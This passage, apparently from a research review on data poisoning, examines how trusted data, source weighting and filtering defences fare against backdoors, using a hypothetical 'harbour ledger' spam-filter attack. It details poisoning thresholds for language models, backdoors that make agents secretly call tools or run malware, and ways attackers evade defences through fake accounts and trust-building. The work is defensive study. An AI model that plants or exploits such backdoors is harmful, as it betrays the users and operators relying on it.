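Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, studied network intrusion detection systems in which two of ten clients were hostile. The attack's trigger added a fixed amount to several measurements of network traffic. When the amount was large, the attack succeeded 95% of the time with no defence and 93% with FLTrust. When the amount was a tenth as large, FLTrust reduced the success rate from 40% to 23%. FLTrust worked better against the large trigger on another traffic dataset, where it reduced the success rate from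 almost 100% to 59%.

A simple model suggests why large triggers are harder to stop. If a feature contributes its value times its parameter, a trigger ten times larger needs a parameter only a tenth as large to have the same effect. FLTrust limits how far a client can move the parameters, but the attacker can compensate by making the trigger larger when using the backdoor.

### Separating helpful chatbot users from trolls

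*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared judging chatbot users with judging single messages. In the main experiment, users wrote messages and labelled them safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from the labels. Half the users were trolls. Each run had 200 training messages, about ten per user, so it included only about 20 users.

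The researchers trained several models, each on part of the data, and used them to check labels in the part they hadn't seen. One method removed every message whose label the model disagreed with. Another removed all of a user's messages if too many of that user's labels were suspicious. A combined method removed the worst users, then checked the remaining messages one by one. The last method scored each message by combining the model's confidence in its label with the average for the user's other messages.

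The table gives the final classifier's error rates. Guessing at random would give 50%.

| Method | No trolls | Trolls reverse 80% of labels | Trolls give mostly random labels | Trolls mark subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
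| Blend message and user scores | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Remove all troll data (known in advance) | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that methods which consider users work best, and the gain came from combining evidence about users with evidence about single messages. Removing whole users was worse than removing single messages in almost every setting they tried, because trolls who reverse 80% of their labels still get 20% right, and removing the user discards those correct labels too.

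Every filtering method in the table made things worse when trolls wrote abuse without obvious swear words and always marked it safe. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind. The "harbour ledger" attack relies on the same kind of gap. The methods in this experiment didn't use a trusted set, so adding vetted examples of subtle abuse might have helped.

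The researchers also ran a test on 527 messages, rated by crowd workers, from real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. Judging each message partly by the same user's other messages identified poor messages more accurately than judging each one alone. The researchers didn't study repeated retraining, so the experiments don't show whether mistakes about users would grow or shrink over several rounds of it.

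### Fake accounts

Weighting by account gives attackers a reason to open more accounts. Suppose 9,000 honest accounts each send the company ten live messages, and the company gives every account the same total weight. A single hostile account that sends 50 messages then gets no more weight than an honest one. But if the attacker opens 50 accounts and sends one message from each, they get 50/9,050 of the live weight, or 0.55%. That is about ten times the share they would get if the company weighted every message equally, which would be less than 0.06%.

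A cap on messages per account, which Bursztein recommends after the attempts on Gmail, doesn't cause this problem. It limits an account that sends thousands of reports but has no effect on 50 accounts that send one each. Methods that provably limit each user's influence also become weaker as the attacker adds users.

Fake accounts weaken the other methods too. In the FLTrust example, replacing the hostile client with ten copies raises the change to the trigger's parameter from 0.30 to 0.69. Testing one group at a time can fail because, when one fake account is removed, the others still produce the same effect. Baracaldo and colleagues left the problem of sources that work together to future research. The guarantee by Konstantinov and colleagues fails once half the sources are corrupt, and they proved that adding sources may not help unless each supplies more data.

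The company could group accounts by something that is harder to duplicate, such as a payment card or a verified phone number. It could also combine several clues, as Baracaldo and colleagues suggest. Broader groups catch more fake accounts but put more honest users in the same group as an attacker. For example, a group based on a shared network might include everyone at a university.

### Accounts that behave well until trusted

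An attacker can also build up a good record before sending any poison. Suppose the company scores each message from 0 to 1 by averaging two numbers, the model's confidence in the message's label and its average confidence for the user's other messages. It rejects any message that scores below 0.3. A poisoned message with a confidence of 0.05 would be rejected on its own, but if the sender's other messages average 0.95, its score rises to 0.5 and the filter trains on it.

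The combined method that Ju and colleagues tested is safer here. It can exclude users with bad records, but a suspicious message still has to pass its own check even if the user has a good record. However, honest, reliable users get no extra credit when they report something the model doesn't yet recognise.

FLTrust recalculates trust at every step, so an attacker benefits only from good behaviour within the current step. Perifanis and Pavlidis found that hostile clients with mostly clean data kept positive trust scores and that FLTrust never excluded them.

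Tusar and Sazid added a memory of past trust to a related defence. The average attack success rate fell from 49% to 39%, but results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. Their attackers were also hostile from the start. Baracaldo and colleagues tested devices that each sent either only honest data or only poison, so their results don't show how well grouping works against an account that sends one poisoned message in a hundred.

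### Honest users with unusual data

All these methods treat disagreement with the trusted set, or with most other users, as a warning sign, but honest users can disagree too. Suppose a few hundred pharmacists use the message filter, and the drug names in their normal mail appear in the trusted set only in spam. When they mark this mail as legitimate, their labels look like an attack. A check on single messages would reject those reports, but a check on users might also discard all their other reports.

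In the Amazon experiment, reviews of unrelated products could lose weight even though nobody had tampered with them. That was reasonable because the model only had to work for one product, whereas a spam filter has to work for pharmacists as well as for most users.

Tusar and Sazid saw a possible case of this problem when they rebuilt another published defence from its description. Their version did no better than no defence, and they think it excluded honest clients with unusual data. They couldn't get the original code, so their settings may have caused the poor result.

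An unrepresentative trusted set makes such mistakes more likely. Cao and colleagues varied the share of trusted examples that came from a single class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, FLTrust's error rate without an attack rose from 18% when that share was a tenth to 90% when it was four-fifths. *XFED* (2026) reports that, on a different dataset, a more skewed trusted set also made FLTrust easier to poison.

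The company could add vetted mail from pharmacists to the trusted set. Their reports would then agree with some of the trusted examples and gain weight under both FLTrust and source weighting. But the company can't collect those examples until it knows the group exists, and a weighting rule that has discarded the pharmacists' reports makes the group harder to notice.

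## Does adding more trusted data dilute a backdoor?

Adding trusted data often does little to weaken a backdoor, and in some experiments it made the backdoor much stronger. It helps mainly when the new examples contradict what the attacker is teaching the model, which trusted examples without the trigger seldom do.

Adding trusted data lowers the poisoned share of the training data but not the number of poisoned examples. Suppose the message-filter company adds 900,000 vetted messages to its usual 100,000. The 50 "harbour ledger" messages then make up 0.005% of the data instead of 0.05%, but the filter still trains on all 50. The extra messages protect the filter only if the backdoor's success depends more on the share of poisoned examples than on their number.

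### When 250 documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smallest sizes, the researchers also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times.

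Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's normal training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

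Larger models might have been more susceptible to poisoning, which would hide some of the benefit of the extra clean text. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared 24 models and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data. But the amount of clean text also made little difference in the runs with half and double the text, which kept the model's size fixed.

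The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what an operator does in a retraining round. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. In a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the trigger made the model answer in German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

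The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

By this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula, so the exact numbers matter less than how weakly they depend on the size of the dataset.

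The way networks train helps to explain this. Suppose the company trains its filter on batches of 32 messages and goes through the data once. A poisoned message contributes a thirty-second of one training step, whether the dataset fills a thousand batches or a million. Extra clean messages add steps but don't shrink that contribution. They weaken the backdoor only if they undo what the model learned from the poisoned messages, and messages without "harbour ledger" hardly do that.

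In another experiment that fits this account, Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

### When the attack needs more examples

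The number 250 applies to one simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that makes an AI agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. The runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 harmless ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and the share of the data that was poisoned didn't predict it. The amount of harmless data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the fine-tuning experiments on Llama, where it varied a hundredfold.

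The harmless data in *SilentCall* helped the attacker by keeping the backdoor tied to its trigger. When poison outnumbered harmless examples, a defender could detect the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more demanding behaviour in an agent that works in a computer's command line. The backdoor makes the agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the model's initial training text, then trained the model on clean data in three further stages. They counted the attack as successful on a test prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

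When Hu and colleagues used a rare string of characters as the trigger and poisoned 0.1% of the text, the attack succeeded on an average of 10.5% of prompts over three runs of a model with four billion parameters. They compared one of those runs, in which the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts, with one run at each lower rate of poisoning. The attack succeeded on 0.8% of prompts at a rate of 0.01% and on 1.4% at 0.0005%, a slight rise that they attribute to chance. The lowest rate still meant 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also kept the size of the corpus fixed, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and we can't tell from the results which of them mattered.

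### Clean training after the poison

Clean data can weaken a backdoor more when it comes after the poison than when it is mixed in with it, but the effect varies. Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, and the speed depended on how they had arranged the poison. In a related run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the one before. In fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples after the poison eventually brought the rate close to zero.

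Two other experiments got different results from a single clean stage of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples in supervised fine-tuning produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A clean round of DPO, which trains the model on pairs of responses, then deactivated it. Hu and colleagues also used clean DPO, but when their trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the backdoor's success rate only fell from 92.0% to 91.3%. The poisoned stage and the planted behaviour both differed between the two experiments, so it is unclear why the second backdoor lasted.

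For the message-filter company, a slow weakening of the backdoor helps only if the attacker stops. If 50 new "harbour ledger" messages arrive every week, each retraining round can reverse the weakening caused by the clean messages.

### The 5% threshold in human feedback

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage. A well-known example is *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The attacker was one of the people comparing answers, and added the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marked the more harmful answer as better.

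Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the trigger from 73.3% to 42.5%. The chatbot was harder to corrupt and became reliably harmful after the trigger only when about 5% of the data was poisoned. This may be partly because the attacker doesn't choose the answers the chatbot writes during the second stage. Poisoning 3% was enough if the chatbot trained for two passes instead of one, or if the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder.

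Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoning rate mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts seen during training, because two passes over data that was 3% poisoned worked less well than one pass over data that was 5% poisoned. But seeing the same examples twice may teach a model less than seeing new ones. The dataset size also never changed, so 5% always meant about 2,100 conversations. The results are therefore equally consistent with a backdoor needing a minimum number of poisoned examples or a minimum share of the data.

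Later work on preference data hasn't settled on a percentage either. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the pairs used for DPO gave attack success rates of only 30% for one model and 7% for another, even though both had learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned pairs. This is possibly because DPO teaches a model to rank one response above another, which doesn't necessarily make the preferred response likely. But *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier research in which 0.5% was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis showing that an attacker who can only add new comparisons may need a large number of them.

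These papers used different models, behaviours and measures of success, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. In the chatbot-voting experiment by Hillel and colleagues, poisoning about 1% of the votes was enough to change multiple-choice answers, which is a reason to distrust any general safe percentage.

### When the share does matter

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer case in which the percentage of poisoned data determines the outcome. The researchers told one model to love a particular subject, such as Catholicism, and to answer ordinary questions concisely. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the subject and fine-tuned another model on the rest. The second model still picked up the preference. For example, it became much more likely to choose Catholicism when asked to name its favourite religion.

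The researchers then mixed poisoned and clean answers in different amounts. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Doubling the number of poisoned examples made little difference when their share stayed at 40%. This comparison used one model, one subject and two dataset sizes, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

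The result is probably due to the attack having no trigger. The attack is meant to change the model's answers on all inputs, so every clean answer is an example of how to respond without the preference. More trusted data, or more weight on it, should help against attacks like this, as it does with the parcel-delivery scam described earlier.

Dilution could be especially useful here because filtering is difficult. Word-frequency checks and a language model used as a judge caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples, even when designed with full knowledge of the attack. Having another model rewrite every answer also failed to remove the preference.

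Draganov and colleagues also trained a backdoored model, which favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. They used 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples and didn't report other mixtures, so it isn't known whether the poisoned share of the data still determines if the poisoning works when the preference depends on a trigger.

Clean examples can also weaken a triggered behaviour if they contain the trigger. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in six settings where the training data taught a model both a useful and an unwanted behaviour, such as writing in French and writing in capital letters. They added a prompt requesting the unwanted behaviour to the examples that showed it, and the prompt then worked much like a trigger. When they replaced up to half of the unwanted responses under this prompt with clean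 ones, the unwanted behaviour under the prompt declined roughly in proportion, so replacing half of the responses removed about half of it.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues call this "backdoor dilution". It worked because they had chosen the trigger themselves, whereas the message-filter company would first have to discover the trigger phrase, "harbour ledger".

### When clean data strengthens the backdoor

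In some cases, a model needs clean data to learn the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that contained nothing but numbers. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data when it starts as a copy of the model that wrote the data. But a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered Michael in German.

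The researchers then kept the poisoned examples the same and added clean number lists, which the original model had written for other users without the instruction to use German. As they added more, the trained model answered Michael in German more often. With 100,000 clean lists, it did so 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

They found similar effects with other data:

| Behaviour the trigger should cause | Poisoned examples | Similar clean examples added | Rate without clean data | Rate with clean data |
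|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering Michael in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Giving Michael answers typical of the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reading marked digits as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the second experiment, the poisoned examples answered Michael with outdated bird names, and the clean examples answered other users with current ones. An automated judge decided which answers sounded like the 19th century. The judge was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers from another model that it had flagged, only 55.5% clearly showed the trait. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain.

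The effect also appeared in the digit classifier, so it isn't limited to language models. The researchers trained the network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a small white patch in the corner, all labelled 7, and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network rarely read a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, it made this mistake 60.5% of the time.

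The patch almost always worked on digits from 0 to 4, with or without the clean images. In this experiment, the clean images allowed the backdoor to spread to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

### Why the type of clean data matters

A larger dataset alone doesn't explain these results. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned number lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required, the model still gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones raised the rate of German answers to 4% at most. In the digit experiment, adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the error rate from 9.8% to 6.2%.

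Unrelated clean data usually had no such effect. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate stayed at 0%. But mixing unrelated data with the clean lists didn't eliminate the effect. In a smaller experiment, the rate was 33.6% when all the clean examples were number lists, and 28.4% or 10.4% when half were general instructions, depending on who had written the answers.

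The match doesn't always have to be close. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks, under a prompt that told it to care only about passing. When the model trained on these alone, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under the same prompt were harmful or hostile. The rate rose to 15.7% when 80% of the training set was honest answers to similar tasks, and to 9.7% when that 80% was general instructions.

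The proposed explanation is that clean data shows the model which feature is the trigger. If every number list comes from Michael, the model can't tell whether German goes with Michael or with number lists. It mostly connects German with the lists, which has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. Once it sees many lists from other people that have nothing to do with German, only Michael's name can explain the difference.

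This may also explain why extra clean data neither helped nor hurt in the Llama experiment. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model refused. The data therefore already contained the contrast that trains a model to respond to the trigger, and the other clean data covered different subjects.

Dilution eventually worked in the German experiment, but only when poisoned lists made up a very small share of the data. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, the highest German rates in two runs were 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, they were 0% and 2%. The decline began at around one poisoned example per training batch. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rate in each run was still between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean ones.

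### A formula for the effect

Clarke and colleagues describe their explanation with ridge regression, a simple statistical model that fits data while penalising large changes. It divides the unwanted trait into a part that the model connects with the task and a part that it connects with the trigger. The fraction connected with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here *n_p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n_c* the number of clean ones. The number *q* measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The penalty acts like extra examples without the trait, of which *a* contain only the task and *c* contain only the trigger. The researchers assume that *c* is much larger than *a*, because a name is a small part of the prompt and the model has to change more to react to it.

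The formula follows from two conditions. Let t be the amount of the trait that the model connects with the task, g the amount it connects with the trigger, and r the amount it leaves unexplained. At the best fit,

(a + q·n_c)·t = n_p·r and c·g = n_p·r.

Dividing t by g gives t/g = c/(a + q·n_c). Clarke and colleagues use the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500. Without clean data, the task receives 30 times as much of the trait as the trigger does. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it receives 1.5% as much as the trigger.

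For 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, the formula gives

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03.

With 100,000 clean examples and q = 1, it gives

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 0.76.

If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03 no matter how much the operator adds. The number of poisoned examples also limits L. With 500, no amount of clean data can raise L above 0.25.

The formula predicts that poisoned examples alone will never produce the backdoor, but a smaller language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists and nothing else. The formula also doesn't account for training batches, so it can't explain why very heavy dilution lowered the rate again.

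The experiments were limited to two small language models and a tiny image classifier, with data the researchers had constructed. Nearly all the language-model runs adjusted only a small set of added parameters. When the researchers adjusted all the parameters instead, the model still learned the backdoor but later lost it in six of nine runs. The German backdoor never appeared when they used plain gradient descent instead of an Adam-type optimizer. Nobody has tested the effect on a large production model.

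### What changes when the operator adjusts weights instead

Souly, Draganov, Clarke and their colleagues varied the number of examples, not the loss weights. Adding clean examples doesn't change how much each poisoned example affects its training step, but raising the trusted weight α reduces that effect, at least when the operator multiplies the losses by the weights and the optimizer doesn't cancel the change. Weighting could therefore weaken a backdoor that adding clean examples leaves intact.

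The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment provides indirect evidence for this. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. But a lower learning rate also shrinks the effect of clean examples, so it isn't the same as a lower weight on live data.

The regression formula can include weights, although Clarke and colleagues don't use it that way and the following results are not theirs. In ridge regression, giving an example a tenth of the weight has the same effect as having a tenth as many copies of it. If the operator adds 100,000 clean examples and also cuts the weight of the 5,000 poisoned ones tenfold, the poison counts as only 500 examples:

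L = 1 / (1 + 3 + 0.015) = 0.25.

This is a third of the 0.76 that results from adding clean data alone, but still about eight times the original 0.03.

Raising α changes both terms, since it gives the trusted examples more weight and the live ones less. Suppose a hostile supplier provides all 5,000 live examples and the trusted set has 500 similar ones. Without extra weighting, α is 0.09 and the same formula gives L = 0.25. If the operator keeps the total weight constant and raises α to 0.5, L rises to 0.48 because the model now has a clearer contrast. L falls back to 0.25 at α = 0.9 and to 0.04 at α = 0.99. In this example, giving trusted data moderate extra weight makes the backdoor stronger.

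The company's case is different because most of its live messages are honest. About 89,950 of them lack the phrase "harbour ledger", so the filter already has plenty of examples to contrast with the poisoned ones, and the trusted set adds little. A higher α should therefore mainly reduce the influence of the 50 poisoned messages.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real change of weight. Clean examples made up 5% of their data, but they repeated these often enough to fill 25% of training, without making training longer. They also paired these examples with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted behaviour. On prompts of this kind, the model then showed the behaviour about as rarely as when distinct clean examples made up 25% or 50% of the data. But it still showed the behaviour when a prompt asked for it, so the extra weight on clean data had not removed the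 trigger.

### Features that mark live data as live

An operator may create a trigger accidentally. Live messages often carry features that trusted ones lack, such as an account number, a different template or the name of the app that sent them. Clarke and colleagues relied on such a difference, since Michael's name appeared in every poisoned example and in none of the clean ones. When they removed all names from the training data, the German answers disappeared.

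They also tested a made-up tag, "Deployment: mk-2f", that looks much like an operator's own label. They placed it before 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and added 30,000 ordinary examples without it. The trained model gave harmful answers to between 38.7% and 43.5% of questions with the tag, and to at most 3.6% without it.

Suppose the company buys labelled messages from a supplier whose software adds a distinctive header to each one, and most of the supplier's labels are wrong. The trusted messages have correct labels and no header, so the filter can fit both sets of labels by learning to make mistakes only when it sees the header. A test on trusted messages would then look normal. But if customers use the same software, their incoming mail will also have the header, and the filter will misclassify it.

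A feature shared by all live data is less dangerous when most users are honest, because their messages also contain it and show the correct behaviour. A narrow feature that appears mainly in one hostile source is riskier, and adding more trusted data would not remove that risk unless some of it contained the feature.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tested this. An operator who does this can still group messages by source if the source of each message is stored separately from the text that the model reads. The measure would not help with "harbour ledger", because the attacker put that phrase in the message itself.

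## How clean must the trusted set be, and how does poison get into it?

How clean the trusted set must be depends on the method that uses it. One poisoned image in 100 ruined one detector, but a reweighting method still helped when 20 of its 100 trusted labels were wrong. Poison can get in whenever an operator refills the trusted set from live data without checking each example thoroughly.

Poison in the trusted set is more serious when trusted data has more weight. At α = 0.9, a single "harbour ledger" message labelled "legitimate" in the trusted set would outweigh all 50 in the live data.

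### Five defences with a contaminated trusted set

Zeng and colleagues ran five existing defences on images, first with a clean trusted set and then with some poison in it. Four of the tests used a simple backdoor triggered by a small patch, and the fifth used random wrong labels.

| Defence and its purpose | Measure | Guessing or no defence | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
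| Frequency detector: find poisoned images | Share of poisoned images found (higher is better) | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11%, with 1 poisoned in 100 |
| MNTD: recognise backdoored models | AUC (higher is better) | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78%, with 10 in 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | Attack success rate afterwards (lower is better) | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67%, with 30 in 1,000 |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | Attack success rate afterwards (lower is better) | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82%, with 8 in 1,000 |
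| Meta-Weight-Net: learn despite wrong labels | Accuracy (higher is better) | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84%, with 20 in 100 |

AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one.

The defences differ greatly in how much contamination of the trusted set they tolerate. Meta-Weight-Net kept more than half of its improvement over ordinary training when 20% of its trusted labels were wrong, while I-BAU kept less than a fifth of its improvement when 0.8% of its trusted set was poisoned. Zeng and colleagues conclude that less than 1% poison can badly damage these defences, but only the I-BAU test used less than 1%. The table gives one level of contamination per defence, so it doesn't show where each begins to fail.

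Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both add a trigger to some trusted images and retrain the model to give the right answer despite it. I-BAU adds it to fewer images, so their effect is more easily outweighed by a few poisoned images that train the model to do the opposite. The frequency detector did worse than random deletion after one mistake, probably because it learned from that example to treat the trigger as normal. Meta-Weight-Net may have done better because random wrong labels are spread across many classes, so their effects partly cancel out. An attacker would choose wrong labels that all favour the same class.

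### How well people and software find clean data

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people could keep a trusted set clean. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each one 1,000 small photographs, 100 of them poisoned. The inspectors saw each photograph with its label and decided whether it was clean and matched the label. Together, the inspectors covered 16 attacks.

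The researchers separately tested five automated tools on four attacks. Each tool had to pick the 100 images of the attacked class that looked least suspicious.

| What the attacker changed | Poisoned images that people missed | Clean share of a random selection | Clean share of the tools' selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label only | 8% | 83% | 69% to 93% |
| The image only | Over 86% | 90% | 0% to 94% |
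| Both | 11% | 67% | 62% to 76% |

People were good at noticing wrong labels but very poor at noticing altered images with correct labels. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images, so they did little better than chance when only the image had changed.

Even the better results leave too much poison for some defences. If inspectors miss 11% of the poison and reject 9% of the clean images, a collection that was 10% poisoned is about 1.3% poisoned after the review. I-BAU failed with less poison than that. If the attacker changed only the images, about 9.5% of the reviewed collection would be poisoned.

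Each of the five tools did worse than random selection against at least one attack. One of them selects images close to a reconstructed "typical" member of their class. Against a backdoor attack that left the labels correct, every image it selected from the attacked class was poisoned.

These photographs were only 32 pixels wide, and people might do better with larger images or with text. A reviewer of the company's mail could read the words "harbour ledger" but would have no obvious reason to reject them in an otherwise normal message with the right label.

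### Splitting the data against itself

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, needs no clean examples to start with. As described earlier, it looks for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does badly on the other. With B as the training part, the problem is:

choose B to maximise the sum of L(θ(B), z) over all examples z outside B.

Here θ(B) is the model that training on B produces, and L is its loss on one example.

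Trying every split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. As in Meta-Weight-Net, a small network sets the weight from the example's loss. For each batch, the algorithm makes a trial update to the main model, adjusts the weighting network to increase the loss on the low-weight examples, and then makes the actual update to the main model. It first makes one ordinary pass through the data, then one pass using this procedure.

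Five separately trained copies then score randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred versions of every image. Clean images tend to keep a high weight under these changes. Meta-Sift averages the scores and takes the highest-scoring images from each class.

In the tests, the 1,000 images Meta-Sift chose worked as well as a clean trusted set. Attack success after I-BAU was 10.65% with Meta-Sift's selection, 12.58% with known clean images, and 96.55% with a random selection from the poisoned data. When the researchers added noise to the poisoned images to make them score well, the 1,000 chosen images were still clean.

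The method assumes that most examples in each class are clean, and it becomes less reliable as the operator requests more clean examples. On a dataset of about 39,000 traffic sign images, it could select roughly 4,000 clean images when the attacker had changed only labels, but about 2,000 when the attacker had changed only images. Correctly labelled poison is harder to separate from clean data because a model trained on clean data may already perform well on it.

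### Using confirmed poison as well

Most defences use the clean examples that a review finds but ignore any confirmed poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both. In its main tests, on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, it needed only 22 verified images. Twenty were clean, two from each of the ten classes, and two were poisoned.

Training a classifier on 22 images would simply memorise them. SAGE instead trains a network on a different image collection, so that images of the same class get similar numerical descriptions. It then compares every unverified image with the 22 verified ones. If s_j is its similarity to verified image j, its poison score is

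(sum of e^(τ·s_j) over the poisoned images) / (sum of e^(τ·s_j) over all 22 images).

SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. The setting τ controls how much the closest matches dominate the score. An image equally similar to all 22 examples scores only 2/22, or 9%. With τ = 13, one of the values Han and colleagues report, SAGE removes an image only if it is at least about 0.18 more similar to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones, on a scale from −1 to 1.

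The main tests used three attacks that subtly alter 500 training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average in every setting and discarded no more than 2% of the data. It cut the success rate of the two stronger attacks from 75–100% of trials to 0–5%. Han and colleagues also tested Meta-Sift, which found at most 105 of the 500, but they used it to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, and it is meant to select a small clean set.

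SAGE was weaker against backdoors. It lowered the success of four attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it found only half the poison, but that still cut attack success from 30% to 10%. SAGE also wrongly discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when Han and colleagues picked its clean examples at random, several times as many as when they took equal numbers from each class.

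Han and colleagues didn't test what happens when a poisoned image is mistakenly verified as clean, but the formula allows an estimate. Suppose one such image is as similar to a poisoned candidate as each of the two confirmed poisoned images is, and the other images verified as clean barely affect the score. The candidate then scores about 2/3, and SAGE still removes it. With two such images, the score falls just below 1/2, and SAGE keeps the candidate.

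The experiments also didn't include attackers who adapt to the method, for example by making their poisoned images less alike. The method requires the operator to have already caught some of the poison. After discovering the "harbour ledger" backdoor, the company could use a method like this to look for related messages with different wording. That wouldn't work for an attack the company hadn't noticed, because it would have no confirmed examples.

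Filtering without any verified examples is possible but discards more honest data. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns that many poisoned image-and-caption pairs have to share, such as a repeated phrase attached to unrelated pictures. Across 19 attack settings, its filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. At that rate, the company would lose nearly 4,900 honest messages a week. The filter also missed some adaptive attacks and discarded data even when there was no poison.

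### How live data becomes trusted

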